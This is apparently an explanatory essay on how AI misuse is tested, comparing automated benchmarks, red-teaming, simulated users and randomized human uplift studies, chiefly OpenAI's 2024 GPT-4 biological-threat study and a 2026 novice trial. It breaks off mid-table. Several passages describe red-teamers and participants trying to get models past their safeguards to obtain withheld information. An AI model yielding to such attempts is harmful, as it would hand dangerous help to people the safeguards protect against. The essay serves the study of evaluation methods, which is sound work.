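# Why tests of AI misuse use human participants instead of automated prompting

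## Red-teaming, benchmarks, simulated users and uplift studies

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, write, summarise and translate. A model that can explain chemistry to a student can in principle explain it to somebody who wants to hurt people, so developers and governments test models for misuse. In some tests, a script sends the model a list of questions and software marks the replies. In others, people try to complete a task using the model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) examined whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, with biology experts and students as participants.

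Each kind of test supports only certain conclusions. In a project overview, the security non-profit NTI (2026) separates four things that a test may examine: a bare model, a complete system with its settings, the protections around it, and how access to AI changes what people can do. NTI adds that none of these tests measures biological risk directly.

Those protections, called safeguards, are the training and filters that make a model refuse a harmful request or withhold part of the answer. They complicate testing because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have produced the answer. Testers who want to know what the model could produce work on elicitation, which means using prompting (the wording of their messages), extra training and tools to get the best performance out of it. A poor result may reflect a weak model or just too little effort by the tester.

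Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who wants to misuse it. The practice began in the military and spread to cybersecurity and then to AI. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that it has narrowed in AI from thinking critically about a whole system to mostly looking for flaws in single models.

An invented, harmless task helps show how the tests differ. A beginner has inherited a 1950s mains radio that hums loudly and plays nothing. The cause is often a worn-out capacitor, a part that smooths the current from the mains. As a safeguard against electric shocks, a developer has trained its model to refuse questions about opening old radios and to recommend a repair shop. Would the model help the beginner anyway?

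### The automated benchmark

In an automated benchmark, a script sends the model a fixed set of questions and scores its replies against stored answers. For the radio, an engineer might write 200 multiple-choice questions on faults and repairs, and the script would report the share the model answers correctly. This is a standalone score, meaning the model's result with no person involved. It measures whether the model knows the material, provided that the safeguards do not interfere. If the model refuses some questions and the script counts refusals as errors, the score understates what the model knows.

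Benchmarks are cheap to run, and testers can reuse the same questions on later models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST describes them as a common tool that may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every purpose of evaluation.

When an engineer writes a multiple-choice question about which part to suspect when a mains radio hums, the question gives the relevant symptom in the right words and a short list of possible answers. A beginner with a faulty radio has no such list and may not think the hum worth mentioning. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that multiple-choice benchmarks often leave out how a system interacts with its users. *ChatBench* (2025) turned questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark,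 into conversations between real users and a model, so that the same questions could be used in both kinds of test.

### Free red-teaming by people

In red-teaming, the organisers give ten testers access to the model and ask them to get complete repair steps for the radio out of it, by whatever route they can think of. The organisers keep the transcripts and record which attempts worked and how much effort they took. This tests whether someone can get the model to give those steps.

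In red-teaming, unlike in a benchmark, the tester reacts to the model's responses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists this live exchange between expert and model as a key element of red-teaming, along with the focus on whether safeguards hold against an adversary. Red-teamers may also attack more than the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, describes the aim as emulating real attacks on entire products, whereas a benchmark examines only the model.

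Software can do some red-teaming. For instance, a script can send a list of forbidden requests and count the refusals. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI institutes, mentions such refusal tests as red-teaming that evaluators can automate. These tests are also automated prompting, because software writes the messages instead of a person.

If a red-teamer gets the repair steps from a model, that shows the model can give them out. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) value red-teaming for this kind of existence proof in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ten failed attempts are much weaker evidence that a model can't give out the steps, because an eleventh tester might have succeeded.

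### The conversation with a simulated user

A simulated user is a second language model instructed to play a person. The tester writes a role ("you own a screwdriver, you know nothing about circuits, your grandfather's radio hums") and lets the two models talk for several turns. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes two jobs for these simulators, writing the user's side of the conversation and rating the help afterwards. The tester can then count how many transcripts contain the right diagnosis, and so learn whether a user who behaved like the simulated one would get the help.

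*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) observes that when a simulator receives a goal in its instructions, the designer has supplied its willingness to pursue that goal, so the test cannot measure that willingness. A real beginner may give up after the first refusal.

The simulator can also supply too much information. If the simulated beginner writes that the filter capacitor looks suspicious, it has given away the answer, even if the sentence sounds natural. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) treats a conversation as potentially invalid when the simulator supplies information that the original user never gave. It accepts a simulated user as a measuring tool only if the designers specify and audit what the simulator may reveal, how closely it must match the person it imitates, and which faults remain.

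### The human uplift study

Uplift is how much better people do a task with access to an AI model than with the resources they already had. A human uplift study measures it by comparing people who have the model with people who do not, usually after assigning them at random. In the radio version, 200 beginners each get an afternoon to repair an identical humming radio. A coin toss assigns about half of them to the treatment group, which has the model and the internet, and the rest to the control group, which has only the internet. Graders who do not know who was in which group record whose radio plays, which shows whether people do better with the model.

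The logic is that of a drug trial. For each beginner $i$, two outcomes are conceivable: $Y_i(1)$, the result of an afternoon with the model, and $Y_i(0)$, the result of an afternoon without it. That person's own uplift is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, and nobody can observe it, because each person has only one first afternoon with the radio. Random assignment solves the problem for averages. Since chance alone decides who gets the model, the control group's average is a fair estimate of how the treatment group would have done without it:

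$$\text{estimated uplift} = \bar{Y}_{\text{with model}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{without model}}$$

Measured uplift can be zero or negative, so Paskov and colleagues call the name "uplift study" a misnomer. Organizations also use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND has applied "uplift" to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has linked uplift studies to the help AI gives bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model, with no people in the comparison. Under the same guidelines, a sound claim should name the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the comparison and the period. For the radio, such a claim might be "among adult beginners, an afternoon with this model raised the share of repaired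 radios by X percentage points over internet search alone".

### Capability, accessibility and uplift

Suppose that all four teams have finished, with these invented results.

| Test | Result for the radio |
|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | 184 of 200 questions right (92%) |
| Free red-teaming | 3 of 10 testers obtained full repair steps |
| Simulated user | 70 of 100 conversations contained the right diagnosis |
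| Human uplift study | 58 of 100 radios repaired with the model, 55 of 100 without |

These results don't contradict each other. The benchmark shows capability, which is what the model can produce under favourable conditions. The red-teamers measured accessibility, which is whether users can get that knowledge out of the model despite its safeguards and their own limits. The simulated conversations also give evidence about accessibility, but only for users who resemble the simulator. Uplift in this example is three percentage points, but with groups of a hundred the margin of error is about fourteen points either way, so the study did not detect an effect. Perhaps hobbyist websites already explain humming radios well enough that the model adds little.

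The opposite could easily happen. A model with a mediocre benchmark score might greatly help beginners with an obscure set that no website covers, while a model with an excellent score might provide no uplift because its safeguards work.

An application's risk score can depend heavily on the type of test. In the pilot of its ARIA programme, NIST (2025) tested chatbot applications with fixed prompts, red-teaming by people, and what it calls field testing, in which people use the application for their own purposes. The tasks were harmless: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal, and planning a trip. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, and the red-teamers had instructions to make the application reveal them. Annotators labelled the dialogues, and NIST converted the labels into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. One travel application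 scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts, 3.52 under red-teaming and 3.06 in field testing. A meal planner scored highest on the fixed prompts, at 6.30, compared with 3.74 under red-teaming and 3.56 in field testing.

These figures deserve caution because NIST lists only five fixed prompts for the travel task and eight for the meals, and the annotators' questions differed somewhat between types of test. Still, the travel application looked nearly faultless in the scripted tests but scored worse when people used it, while the meal planner looked riskier in the scripted tests than in the tests with people. The pilot cannot show whether the applications helped, because no testers did the tasks without one.

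### Why red-teaming without a control group cannot measure uplift

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group as well as human participants. If the radio team had skipped the control group and given all its beginners the model, it might have found that 58 in 100 repaired their radios. The uplift would be 3 percentage points if 55 in 100 would have managed with a search engine, but 53 points if only 5 in 100 would have. Even a careful reading of the transcripts would not show which was true. Paskov and colleagues say that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure needed for a reliable causal estimate.

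The usual aims of red-teaming also make it a poor way to measure uplift, because organisers tend to pick skilled testers and welcome a single spectacular success, whereas uplift is typically an average over a defined population.

Having each person work first without the model and then with it does not fully solve this problem, because people also improve with practice and extra time. Gupta and colleagues used this before-and-after comparison to measure what they call revisionist uplift, the improvement of an existing plan. No group worked a second day without the model, so the gain on day two mixes the model's help with the benefit of another day. They also compared plans made from scratch by people who had the model from the start and people who had only public tools, and that comparison does not have this weakness.

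A red-teaming exercise can also measure uplift. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND study that randomly assigned 15 red-team cells to plan biological attacks with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the study could measure uplift because some cells worked without a model.

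### Validity, and the difference between finding out and doing

Three kinds of validity matter most in judging such studies. Construct validity is the degree to which a study measures what it is meant to measure. Internal validity is the degree to which the difference between the groups comes from access to the model. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models.

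The radio study could fail on internal, external or construct validity. Its internal validity is weaker if control participants secretly use a chatbot on their phones. Its external validity is weaker if the volunteers are all engineering students, because the result may not apply to retired schoolteachers. Its construct validity is weaker if the organisers want to know whether participants can repair radios but collect written repair plans instead, to save money and avoid electric shocks.

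For safety, misuse tests often ask participants to write a plan instead of carrying out the task. A written plan measures information acquisition, which means finding, checking and assembling the knowledge that a task needs. It doesn't measure whether the participant can carry out the task. For example, a beginner repairing a circuit board may correctly identify the faulty capacitor and list the right replacement, then ruin the board with a soldering iron. A model could help a lot with the plan and hardly at all with the soldering, or the reverse, if its main use is to talk a nervous person through each joint.

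Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticised RAND and OpenAI for broad conclusions about the risk of an attack that may have gone beyond what their studies measured. RAND had examined the ability to generate a plan, and OpenAI's participants had looked for key pieces of information. Other researchers have since tested practical laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, recorded how volunteers performed a physical protocol.

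## The argument for human participants

OpenAI's study, published on 31 January 2024, explained its design with three principles. The first is its reason for recruiting people: "Fully understanding information access requires testing with human participants." The second is that a thorough test should draw out everything the model can do. The third is that testers should measure the risk from AI by how much it improves on the resources people already have.

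The claim covers only access to information. OpenAI also considered whether AI might help someone devise a new kind of threat, but set that question aside because it thought access to information about known threats was the more immediate risk. It wanted the study to work as a tripwire, a test whose result would signal a need for caution and further testing.

### The premises and what would refute them

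OpenAI gives its reasoning in a few sentences. Written out in full, with one assumption that OpenAI leaves unstated, the argument is:

1. A malicious person might use a model in many different ways, and a test of misuse should reflect them.
2. A model often gives better information when a person tailors the prompts, corrects mistakes and asks follow-up questions.
3. An automated benchmark fixes the questions, the accepted answers and the elicitation in advance, which leaves no room for tailoring, correction or follow-up.
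4. The risk from a model is what it adds to existing resources, above all the internet.
5. Volunteers can stand in for malicious users (the unstated assumption).

Testers need human participants, some with the model and some without it, to measure how much the model improves malicious people's access to dangerous information.

The first premise is that misuse is varied. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), who ran RAND's exercise with 15 red-team cells, independently reached a similar view in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They argue that automated red-teaming is inadequate because past attacks show creativity, and that heavy standardisation prepares defenders for a short list of expected threats and leaves them exposed to the rest. The premise would be false if most offenders typed the same few requests, since a script could reproduce those. Nobody had records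 to test this at the time. Walsh noted in March 2024 that there were no reported cases of biological misuse involving AI.

**The value of a person in the conversation (premise 2).** OpenAI cites one experiment for this premise, from *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021). Twenty people at a large software company each did one of two harmless writing tasks, either turning blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly paragraph with suggestions or making English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. They did the task twice with the same model, once in a plain text box and once in an interface that split the work into a chain of smaller prompts, feeding each step's output into the next. Two raters who did not know which interface had produced which text preferred the chained version 85% and 80% of the time.

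That is decent evidence that the way people work with a model affects what they get from it. But both conditions used human participants, so the experiment cannot show that a person gets more out of a model than a script does. Some of the gain may also have come from the default chains, which the researchers had built in advance and which a script could run too.

A direct test would give the same model and tasks to people and to a well-designed script. If the script did as well or better, OpenAI's premise that people get more from a model than a script does would be false, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does report that models working alone often outperformed the novices they were helping. Testers could still need human participants. If people get less from a model than a script does, the benchmark is still inaccurate, as OpenAI holds, but it overstates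 what people would obtain instead of understating it, and testers need people to measure by how much.

Premise 3, about fixed benchmarks, is true almost by definition, but it supports the conclusion only if fixed benchmarks and human participants are the only options. OpenAI's contrast omits software that reads a reply, notices a mistake and asks again, which is also automated prompting. If a simulated user's follow-up questions led to the same results as a person's, the limits of fixed benchmarks would not show that the tests need people.

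OpenAI's own study also fixed its questions and its marking scheme, but it left participants to decide what to ask the model, which replies to believe, and when to give up on it and search the web.

Earlier red-teaming had shown that people could get models such as GPT-4 to share information relevant to biological threats. As OpenAI points out, this does not show that the models made the information easier to obtain than it already was. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticizes early research for the same reason, and lists a 2023 study by Soice and colleagues, with 9 to 12 participants, as making no comparison with internet access.

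The need for a control group without AI may be a better reason to recruit people than the argument about follow-up questions. Someone in that group has to do the searching, and an automated benchmark has no output to score without the model. A software agent could search instead, but a capable one would itself be an AI system, so its results would not show what people can do without AI.

The premise that a model's risk is what it adds to existing resources is close to a definition, so evidence is more likely to make it hard to apply than to refute it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so participants in an "internet-only" group may get AI help without looking for it. Other models also become existing resources. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with novices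 that compared Beam, a new model, with Kimi K3 to judge the marginal risk of releasing Beam. The result was not statistically significant.

Premise 5 is that volunteers can stand in for malicious people. Without it, the study shows only how much a model helps volunteers. The premise would be false if malicious people got much more or much less help from a model than volunteers, for instance because they are more patient or more skilled. OpenAI deliberately selected volunteers unlike malicious people, through vetting that included a criminal background check. OpenAI acknowledges among the study's limitations that a malicious person would not have to stop after five hours and might work in a group.

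### How OpenAI ran the study

OpenAI recruited 50 experts with biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

Within each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned half the participants to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. The control groups could use search engines, online databases, articles and their own knowledge, but OpenAI would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. The model groups could use any sources they found helpful and did not have to use GPT-4.

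To follow its principle of drawing out the model's full abilities, OpenAI arranged training for participants on how to use language models and on the models' common failures. Participants also had time to practise and ask facilitators questions. The experts received a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered risky biological questions without refusing, while the students received the standard version.

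Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a company with biosecurity expertise, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. Walsh describes the experiment as using a single threat scenario, which does not fit OpenAI's account. Every participant did all five tasks, in random order so that practice would not always favour the same tasks.

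OpenAI used five measures:

- *accuracy*, from 1 to 10: whether the answer included all the key steps
- *completeness*, from 1 to 10: whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps
- *innovation*, from 1 to 10: whether the participant found a new approach
- *time taken*
- *difficulty*, from 1 to 10, as rated by the participants themselves

An expert with a PhD in virology graded the first three against a detailed marking scheme. A second expert confirmed the grades, and a language model checked them again. The human graders did not know who had used GPT-4, but they may sometimes have been able to guess because answers from the model groups tended to be longer.

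Participants who missed an early step got no accuracy credit for more advanced steps in the same category, because in practice an early failure would prevent everything after it. Walsh objects that someone who made one early error and got the rest right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. The rule makes sense if the question is whether a plan would succeed, but it discards information about partial knowledge and probably made the scores noisier.

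### The results

| Measure | Experts, change with GPT-4 | Students, change with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation | No clear change; low scores throughout | No clear change; low scores throughout |
| Time taken | No evidence of time saved | No evidence of time saved |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant difference | No significant difference |

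None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. It summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. On two of the five tasks, access to the model brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet.

The gain in completeness may partly reflect how people write things down. A language model produces long, detailed answers, whereas someone searching the web may find a detail, think it important, and still leave it out. OpenAI could not tell whether people in the model groups knew more or had just recorded more.

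### The dispute over statistical significance

By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The more comparisons they make, the more likely it is that one of them will pass by luck. OpenAI compared the groups on each measure, for each task and in each cohort. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. If these were independent and the model had no effect at all, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

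$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, each would have to meet a 0.1% threshold, which is very hard with 25 people per group. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would not have required the correction.

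Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. He wrote that it exists to stop researchers from trying dozens of comparisons and reporting the one that happened to reach significance, whereas this study had an obvious question from the start, which was whether a language model makes people's answers more accurate. He also pointed out that a non-significant result from such small groups does not show there is no effect.

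Marcus is right about the main question, and OpenAI's own remarks support him. OpenAI says that the usual statistical methods aim to prevent false alarms, but that in a test of dangerous capabilities, missing a danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. It also says that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI had counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and among the experts the model group did better on all five. Marcus compares this to five coins all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If the stronger researchers happened to be in the model group, that group would tend to do better on every task.

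He also highlights one task on which 4 of the 25 experts with the model reached the threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. That is four times as many, but only five people reached the threshold in total. If those five would have succeeded with or without the model, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the model group about 17% of the time.

So the study is better evidence of a modest gain in accuracy than "not significant" suggests, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Marcus sensibly proposes repeating the study with more experts and a single test registered in advance.

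### What the participants' records showed

OpenAI logged the web pages that participants visited and the messages they sent to GPT-4. A benchmark cannot produce records like these because it has no participants choosing between sources.

Both experts and students visited fewer web pages per question when they had GPT-4, so the model replaced some of their searching. It did not make them measurably faster, as tasks took roughly 20 to 30 minutes on average with or without it.

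A small but noticeable share of the people with access to GPT-4 either never used it or used nothing else. OpenAI kept them all in the analysis, on the grounds that a real malicious user would also be free to ignore the model. The results therefore measure the effect of having access, which can be smaller than the effect of using it. If the model does nothing for people who ignore it, then

$$\text{effect of access} = \text{share who use the model} \times \text{average effect on those who use it}$$

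Suppose one expert in five had ignored GPT-4. The average gain of 0.88 would then correspond to a gain of 1.1 among those who used it. OpenAI could not drop the non-users and compare the rest with the control group, because people who choose to use a model may differ from people who don't, and the comparison would no longer be randomized.

The records also gave some idea of what the internet-only groups could already do. OpenAI concluded from participants' search histories that detailed information about dangerous agents was easier to find online than it had expected. It took this as a sign that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise is more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. A model can improve people's answers less when they can already find good ones with a search engine.

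A simple text search of the logs found a refusal in 30 student conversations (about 10%) and 3 expert conversations (about 1%). When OpenAI had GPT-4 classify the responses instead, it flagged 28 from students and 17 from experts as refusals. Both counts include some technical faults, such as dropped connections, and they differ sharply for the experts, so the size of the gap between the cohorts is uncertain. OpenAI also observed that students spent "a non-trivial amount of time" trying to get past the safeguards, though it does not say how much. They could have spent that time searching, and a script that counted refusals would not measure the loss.

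### Why the experts' and students' gains are not comparable

The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by only 0.25. This gap suggests that GPT-4 helps experts more, though it may not establish it. Marcus read the results roughly this way, saying that few non-experts reached a worrying score while experts seemed to benefit at every stage.

The study cannot support that conclusion, because the two cohorts used different versions of the model. The experts may have gained more because they knew enough biology to ask better questions. OpenAI found that their questions were more detailed in a small sample of conversations. But the experts may also have gained more because their version did not refuse. OpenAI noticed other differences in that version's answers, such as longer lists and more figures. About half the students also used language models every day, while very few of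 the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of this experience on accuracy, but the groups were too small to rule one out.

The comparison within each cohort is still fair, because access to the model was assigned at random. The expert comparison measures how much GPT-4 could help skilled people if it never refused, and the student comparison measures how much a version with safeguards helped people with less training.

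This difference arose because OpenAI wanted a realistic test, using the model available to the public, but also wanted to measure the model's full abilities, which required removing its refusals. For security reasons, OpenAI allowed only vetted experts to use the unrestricted version, under supervision at a secure site with their phones confiscated.

OpenAI changed the design for its next model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned experts and novices to one of three conditions: the internet, the standard GPT-4o, or a research-only version without refusals. Because both groups included all three conditions, testers can separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals. The card charts the pass rates but does not discuss them, so it leaves open how much of the earlier gap came from refusals.

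### Other limitations, and the age of the result

The participants worked alone for no more than five hours. The limit may not have mattered much for these tasks, since only 2 of the 100 failed to finish and the median time was just over three hours. Still, somebody planning an attack could spend weeks checking and revising. In the RAND study, Mouton and colleagues gave each three-person cell seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. OpenAI suggests several reasons why it saw signs of a gain where RAND did not, including its unrestricted model, larger sample, different scoring and shorter individual tasks. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

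OpenAI also switched off GPT-4's tools, such as web browsing and data analysis, for security reasons, and says these tools could have made the model considerably more useful. The company had no agreed threshold for a dangerous result, and even a precise estimate of 0.88 points would not have shown how much more likely an attack had become.

The numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The standard version in the study dated from June 2023. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach "High" biological capability, which it defines as being able to give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in creating biological or chemical threats. By August 2026, it was treating its models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in this domain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, presents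 the 2024 results from OpenAI and RAND alongside a 2026 study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

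## Whether a person gets more from a model than a script does

*AI Chains*, the experiment OpenAI cited on the value of having a person in the conversation, did not compare people with a script. Wu and colleagues did log what their twenty participants typed, and judging by those logs, people left to themselves often use a model rather badly.

In the plain text box, participants reran the model with no changes 51% of the time, hoping for a better answer. Four of the ten people making flashcards used the model only to translate and wrote the English sentences themselves, even though sample prompts showed that it could write those too. Five of the twenty drifted off task, including one who wanted to find out more about a suspicious man in a practice sentence.

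The interface with chained prompts reduced these problems, and participants who used it corrected the model. They refined the model's existing text in 77% of their manual interventions, compared with 41% in the plain box. But Wu and colleagues did not run the same chains without those corrections, so the effect of the corrections is unknown.

A small test in the same paper, run without users, required the model to find and repair design errors in chart code. A chain of prompts identified the error in all five cases and gave a useful repair in two, while single prompts explained at most one error correctly. This is weak evidence, since there were only five cases and one author marked them, but it suggests that a script could get at least some of the benefit of chaining.

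### A trial with novices, experts and models alone

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is a much better test of OpenAI's premise. Researchers led by Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, released it in February 2026. They compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, and scored the models alone on the same benchmarks.

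The 57 novices came in two cohorts. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six written benchmarks over two months. Each of them alternated between working with and without the models. This within-subject design compares people with themselves, so differences in ability between people matter less. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They did longer coding and planning tasks from two further benchmarks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to only one condition, a between-subject design like that of the radio study described earlier.

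The time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task. People in the treatment condition could use several models and check one against another. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. People in the control condition could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries in the search results. Every 30 minutes, participants in both conditions submitted their best guess and said how confident they were.

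Novices with models did better than those in the control condition on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% in the control condition. On a similar test about work with human pathogens, they averaged 41.3%, compared with 10.4%.

The exception was a long virology task, on which the control group averaged 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given both groups the most important scientific paper at the start, and finding that paper may be the kind of work that a model makes easier.

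Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which the researchers had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices were allowed at least an hour and a half. The experts also worked without language models.

The main weakness is that the first cohort, which produced all the human results on six of the eight benchmarks, had only ten people. They alternated between conditions in a fixed pattern rather than at random. The researchers monitored use of their own platform but could not rule out that somebody in the control condition used a chatbot elsewhere. They paid most of these participants by the hour, without bonuses for right answers, which gave them little reason to cheat.

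### Why an odds ratio of 4.16 does not mean "four times as accurate"

The paper's abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than the control condition, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also puts the gain at about four times. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong:

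$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

After statistical adjustment, the control condition was right about 5% of the time. Its odds were therefore 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, and turning those back into a probability gives

$$p = \frac{0.219}{1 + 0.219} \approx 0.18$$

The paper reports that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. That is a gain of 12 or 13 percentage points and makes novices with models about three and a half times as accurate, though they still got more than four in five answers wrong.

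The difference between 3.5 and 4.16 is small here because right answers were rare. If half the answers in the control condition had been right, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise in accuracy from 50% to 81%, or 1.6 times as accurate. Applying "four times" to an easier task would therefore badly overstate the effect.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. At a control accuracy of 5%, that interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% for novices with models.

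### Novices with models compared with models alone

The researchers got the models' standalone scores on the written benchmarks by sending them each question without examples or follow-up, which is close to the automated benchmark that OpenAI criticised. The novices had everything OpenAI thought would help: for an hour or more per question, they could rephrase, challenge the model, ask again, switch models and search the web.

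| Benchmark | Model alone | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.492 | 0.253 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.605 | 0.422 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.411 (average model) | 0.413 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.211 (best model) | 0.278 |

On most of the benchmarks with data, the best model alone scored highest. On the molecular biology test, it scored nearly twice as high as the novices. Many of the novices would apparently have done better by pasting the question into a model and submitting its reply.

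Part of the gap may come from the choice of model. The researchers could see afterwards which model was best on each benchmark, whereas a novice had to guess. The novices sent about a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro and spread the rest over many other models. But inexperience with language models probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because some participants had worked in model evaluation or prompt engineering.

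People scored 0.278 on Humanity's Last Exam, against 0.211 for the best model and 0.107 for the average one. The researchers take this as a sign that back-and-forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions, but the evidence is thin. They list 18 questions from this benchmark, with one participant on each. Five right answers would give 0.278, and four would give 0.222, barely more than the best model. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this benchmark early because some participants found questions from it posted online in full.

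Novices also outscored the average model on the long virology task, but two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers counted each refusal as zero. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for people, so they marked people and models against different criteria in one part of the task. One advantage of having a person involved is that they can turn to another model when one refuses, though a script could do the same if its designer thought of it.

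### How the novices used the models

On most benchmarks, novices' scores rose between the half-hourly checkpoints when they had models and stayed largely flat when they did not. This supports part of OpenAI's premise, since novices got more from a long conversation than from the start of one. But even with follow-up, they rarely scored as well as the model's own first answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that participants generally deferred to the models' suggestions, and that greater deference was associated with better scores. One would expect this if the models are right more often than the participants. Still, about 83% of the novices tried to check what the models told them, and about 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

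A novice who checks a model's answer may lack the knowledge to do it well and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers suggest that the gap exists partly because participants relied too little on the models. They did not test this, which would have required telling some randomly chosen participants to accept the model's answer.

Participants were overconfident both with and without models, but using models made their confidence somewhat more accurate. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without.

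Participants most often named explanations of concepts (35%) and finding information (25%) as the most useful help, and only 12% named the detection of errors. But in the researchers' analysis of the written responses, the share that showed correction of major errors was 37 percentage points higher when people had models, although the uncertainty is very large (from 6 to 67 points). Independent research and explanation did not change significantly. OpenAI expected people to correct the models' mistakes, but in this trial the models may have done much of the correcting.

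These descriptions of behaviour are less reliable than the scores. The researchers relied partly on language models to label participants' written responses. According to those labels, a language model refused requests from 22% of participants in the control condition, who were not supposed to be using one. Either the software misread their notes or some of them broke the rules. The percentages for deference and checking also fit a group of 77, but only 57 people took part, so they may not be shares of participants.

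The same caution applies to the finding that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. They didn't mention any difficulty in what they wrote, but according to the labels, about a quarter of them met a refusal.

### What patients got from models that knew the answer

A question from a biology benchmark already contains the facts a model needs. In ordinary use, people have to decide what to tell the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that shows how much can go wrong at that point.

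The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

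Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

| Model | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model named one while talking to a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
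| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

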